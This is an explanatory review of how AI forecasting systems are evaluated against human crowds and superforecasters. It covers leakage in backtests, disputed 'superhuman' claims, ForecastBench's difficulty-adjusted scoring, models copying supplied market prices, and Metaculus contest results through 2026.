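The choice of questions may leak answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had answers that could be deduced from the fact that they had already resolved. One question asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The dataset includes only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and by then this one could only have resolved as "yes". But a model would need the information that it was being backtested to make this deduction, and the system's prompts presented the simulated date as today's date.

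News searches are a more serious risk. A website may update an article without changing its date, or show recent headlines beside an old story. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google Search and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each. Later information got through the filters and substantially improved the forecasts. *ForecastGym* (2026) found leaks with every search provider it tested. Neither study tested the 2024 system, which used news services instead of general web search. When the system followed links in a question's background text, it accepted only dated articles from approved news sites. For other articles, it relied on the news services' date ranges.

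Even a faint hint about the outcome can improve a Brier score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treated a leak as something that pulls a forecast part of the way toward the outcome. They studied leaks through training data, but the arithmetic is the same for news. If an honest forecast is off by e, and the leak moves it a fraction w of the way, the score falls from

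e² to (1 − w)²e².

If leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the correct answer, the squared error falls by three quarters. For an event that happens, moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.09.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledged having no proof that such problems had inflated any published result. If leaks did help the system, its true gap behind the crowd was larger than 0.03. Modest leakage could also account for all of its 0.007 lead in the selective setting.

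### The dispute over "human-level"

The paper's presentation drew criticism from nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), a forum post about four AI forecasting papers. The critics worked for FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, and disclosed that much of the company's work would become obsolete if simple systems could forecast at a superhuman level.

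They called Halawi and colleagues' paper by far the best of the four, but objected that its title and conclusions could mislead readers. The paper calls a lead of more than 0.02 over random guessing a "large margin", but describes a system 0.03 behind the crowd as near the crowd's level. The criticism is fair, because the remaining gap was as large as the system's entire gain over the best unaided model. However, the title claims only that the system is "approaching" human level, and the results section reports the gap clearly.

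The crowd is also a demanding standard. In the comments under *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, one reader asked whether it was unfairly high, since a crowd's combined forecast usually beats most of its members. Astral Codex Ten reported that the crowd had scored at the 95th percentile in the newsletter's forecasting contest, and guessed that the Berkeley system, which did not enter, would fall between the 90th and 95th. The system may have been better than a typical participant, but Halawi and colleagues did not compare it with individual forecasters.

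FutureSearch also complained that another of the four papers, which took all its questions from Manifold, used markets where too few people bet for the price to be a good forecast. The complaint could apply in part to the Berkeley test, since 597 of its 914 questions came from Manifold or Polymarket, although the team had removed questions with little trading. The system trailed the crowd by 0.019 on Manifold, 0.030 on Metaculus and 0.045 on Polymarket. Without the Manifold questions, the overall gap would have been about 0.037. Manifold's crowd may therefore have made the system look somewhat better, but this was not true of prediction markets in general, since the gap was largest on Polymarket.

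Another objection seems to rest on a misreading. FutureSearch wrote that the system's search "just ends up finding links to Youtube and random users' Tweets". Those links appear to come not from the system's news search but from a sample entry in the dataset, which lists web addresses that people had posted on the question's page.

Halawi and colleagues have no public reply to the critique on record, but one version of their abstract changed. In the February 2024 preprint, they wrote that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". The abstract on the NeurIPS website has "in a certain relaxed setting" instead. The new wording is more accurate, because the system's lead exceeded the standard errors in only one setting, where it could choose when to forecast. It is unknown whether the critique prompted the change. The PDF in the conference proceedings still has the old wording.

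## Re-tests on fresh questions

In September 2024, seven months after releasing the Berkeley system, Halawi publicly disputed a much bolder claim by another team. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, had just announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote that the bot did better than experienced forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches them is too. The technical report was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

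### Halawi's test of FiveThirtyNine

The bot was simpler than the Berkeley system and used no fine-tuning. Its prompt tells GPT-4o to act as an AI that is superhuman at forecasting and to write search queries. The model summarizes the key facts from the articles, lists reasons for and against the event, and weighs them. It then allows for the fact that news tends to be negative and sensational, gives a tentative probability, checks whether that is sensible, and gives a final answer.

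Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions, letting it search only articles from before a chosen date. It got 87.7% right, give or take 1.4 points, and the crowd got 87.0%, a difference of about one question. In its critique of four forecasting papers, FutureSearch said the bot beat the crowd only after the team adjusted the bot's forecasts, and asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way.

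Halawi ran the team's own code, including its prompts and article search, on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. In a post on X, Halawi reported a Brier score of 0.195 for the bot and 0.141 for the crowd. The bot's score was only about halfway between the crowd's and the 0.25 that comes from guessing 50% on every question.

Halawi first criticized the knowledge cut-off. Phan and colleagues had assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. But GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House at the end of that month, and the Metaculus dataset included a question about it. This example does not show how many questions had the same problem, but even one could matter because the bot led by only about one question.

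Forum readers pointed to a second leak, through the search results. Phan and colleagues had given the example of whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. One reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limiting the results to dates before October 2023. Google dated the top article to August 2022, but its text included updates from April 2024. The bot's code checked date tags in web pages, but this article's publication tag also gave 2022. Even an unedited article can leak information. If an attack happens, older articles that predicted it may attract more readers and rise in the search results, so a bot is more likely to find them.

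Halawi's test fixed the problem with the cut-off but kept the same article search. Any leaks through search would have helped the bot on the new questions too, and it still trailed the crowd by 0.054. However, Halawi had built a competing system and published the result as a post, without a paper, and one forum reader wanted someone else to repeat the test before trusting it. The original test also measured accuracy while Halawi reported Brier scores, so readers cannot tell from the two results how far the bot's performance fell.

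Users of the bot's website found other reasons to doubt its forecasts. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2040. In mid-September 2024, it gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube by 1 October, while Metaculus gave 2%. Phan and colleagues had warned that the bot did poorly on questions that were about to resolve and that its probabilities were not always consistent.

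A co-author of the technical report replied that the team had screened for leaks more carefully than critics assumed. Hendrycks continued to defend the word "superhuman". The announcement had defined it narrowly, as accuracy around the crowd's level, but the bot did not reach even that level on Halawi's questions.

### ForecastBench

Backtests can never fully rule out leaks. ForecastBench, which Halawi and co-authors introduced the same month, avoids leaks by asking only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Karger and colleagues drew the first 1,000 questions at random from a much larger, automatically updated bank. They collected forecasts from dozens of language models, some of which received news articles, and from members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

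The superforecasters' median forecast was the most accurate. The public's median came second, roughly level with the best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. These models may already have been better than a typical member of the public, since a group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

The test uses dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain swimming world record on 28 October 2025. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A new round of 500 questions, half of each kind, now appears every two weeks, and the two halves count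 equally toward the overall score.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A model released in 2026 and tested in a new round cannot be fairly tested on the questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, and an ordinary Brier score would favor whoever got the easier questions. To account for this, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

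For market questions, the market's own error measures the difficulty. If f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and o is the outcome, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)².

If the market gave an event a probability of 0.60 and the event happened, a forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07 (lower is still better). If the market gave it 0.95, a forecast of 0.96 scores only −0.0009, because the question was easy. The leaderboard averages these scores and adds the same constant to everyone's average.

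Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty from everyone's results:

score of forecaster i on question q = a_i + b_q + chance error.

Here a_i stands for how inaccurate the forecaster generally is, and b_q for how hard the question is. Suppose superforecasters beat an old model by 0.04 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on later ones. The superforecasters' estimated lead over the new model is then 0.01, even though the two never answered the same question.

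The method assumes that the old model continues to forecast equally well. A model without access to news may forecast less accurately as its training data age, which would make later questions look harder and new models look better than they are. ForecastBench reduces this problem by including recent figures in the dataset questions, but cannot eliminate it.

On the adjusted scale, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. The public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found a similar order on 464 Metaculus questions. Leading models had better Brier scores than the crowd, although Lu wrote that they only "ostensibly" surpassed it. They did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

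### Copied market prices

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, models get no market prices, news or tools. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, and its models receive the market price in the prompt, usually from about ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 comes from the tournament leaderboard.

Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the market price they were given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so some of GPT-4.5's apparent skill came from the people who had set the prices.

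However, copying market prices can't explain a score better than the superforecasters'. In one count, 57 market questions had resolved, and on those the superforecasters' squared error was on average 0.017 lower than the market price's on the due date. A system that copied the price perfectly would therefore rank below the superforecasters, so one that ranks above them must have improved on the price or been lucky.

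### Results in 2026

Early in 2026, superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their score as 0.40 and the nearest AI system's as 0.59. These must be typos for 0.040 and 0.059, since even uninformed guessing does better than 0.40. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

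AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system was Cassi AI's, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

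For Cassi's overall score, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. This is not good evidence of a difference, but it does not prove that the two were equally accurate. The evidence favored AI more strongly on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Models are much faster than people at looking up long series of data and calculating how often something has happened.

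Cassi's system works much like the 2024 Berkeley system, except that another model reviews the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produces the final forecast.

These results come from the tournament leaderboard, so they do not show that AI systems can match superforecasters without using market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that nobody had examined how much the top systems relied on those prices. It cited a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. In its explanation for one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

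Good Judgment's other main objection is that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. They also worked largely alone, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals. The objection is strong because the benchmark may underestimate what superforecasters can do under good conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026.

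### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests that avoid most of these problems. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, in which ten professional forecasters competed against ten bots on 99 questions. Metaculus picked the professionals for their record on the site and the bots for their results on a separate set of questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see those forecasts. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a news summary but no market price, though a search may find one.

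To compare the teams, Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and calculates

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where each p is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and negative scores favor the professionals. At −20, the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The contests have produced these average scores:

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
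|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result, in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is very close to a tie between a selected team of bots and the professionals. This is the best evidence that AI forecasters have caught up, because both sides answered the same new questions and the professionals could work together. But a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. The questions also resolve within months, so the result is little evidence about longer forecasts.

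Specialized systems now do better than a model with a simple prompt. In spring 2025, the best bot using Metaculus's standard prompt came second out of 96. A year later, the best bot using that prompt came 18th out of 173.

Results from open contests support the same conclusion but are less reliable. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compared such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thought they were close. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) includes a startup founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weak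 evidence because companies whose systems lost money have little reason to advertise it.

### Harder kinds of forecast

Most of these tests use questions about whether a particular event will happen, but people making decisions often need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would affect crime. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but that experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the models did not fully understand the task.

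Both people and AI systems have made poor forecasts about AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. AI also got better at forecasting sooner than expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Five months later, the best systems were already statistically level with that score.
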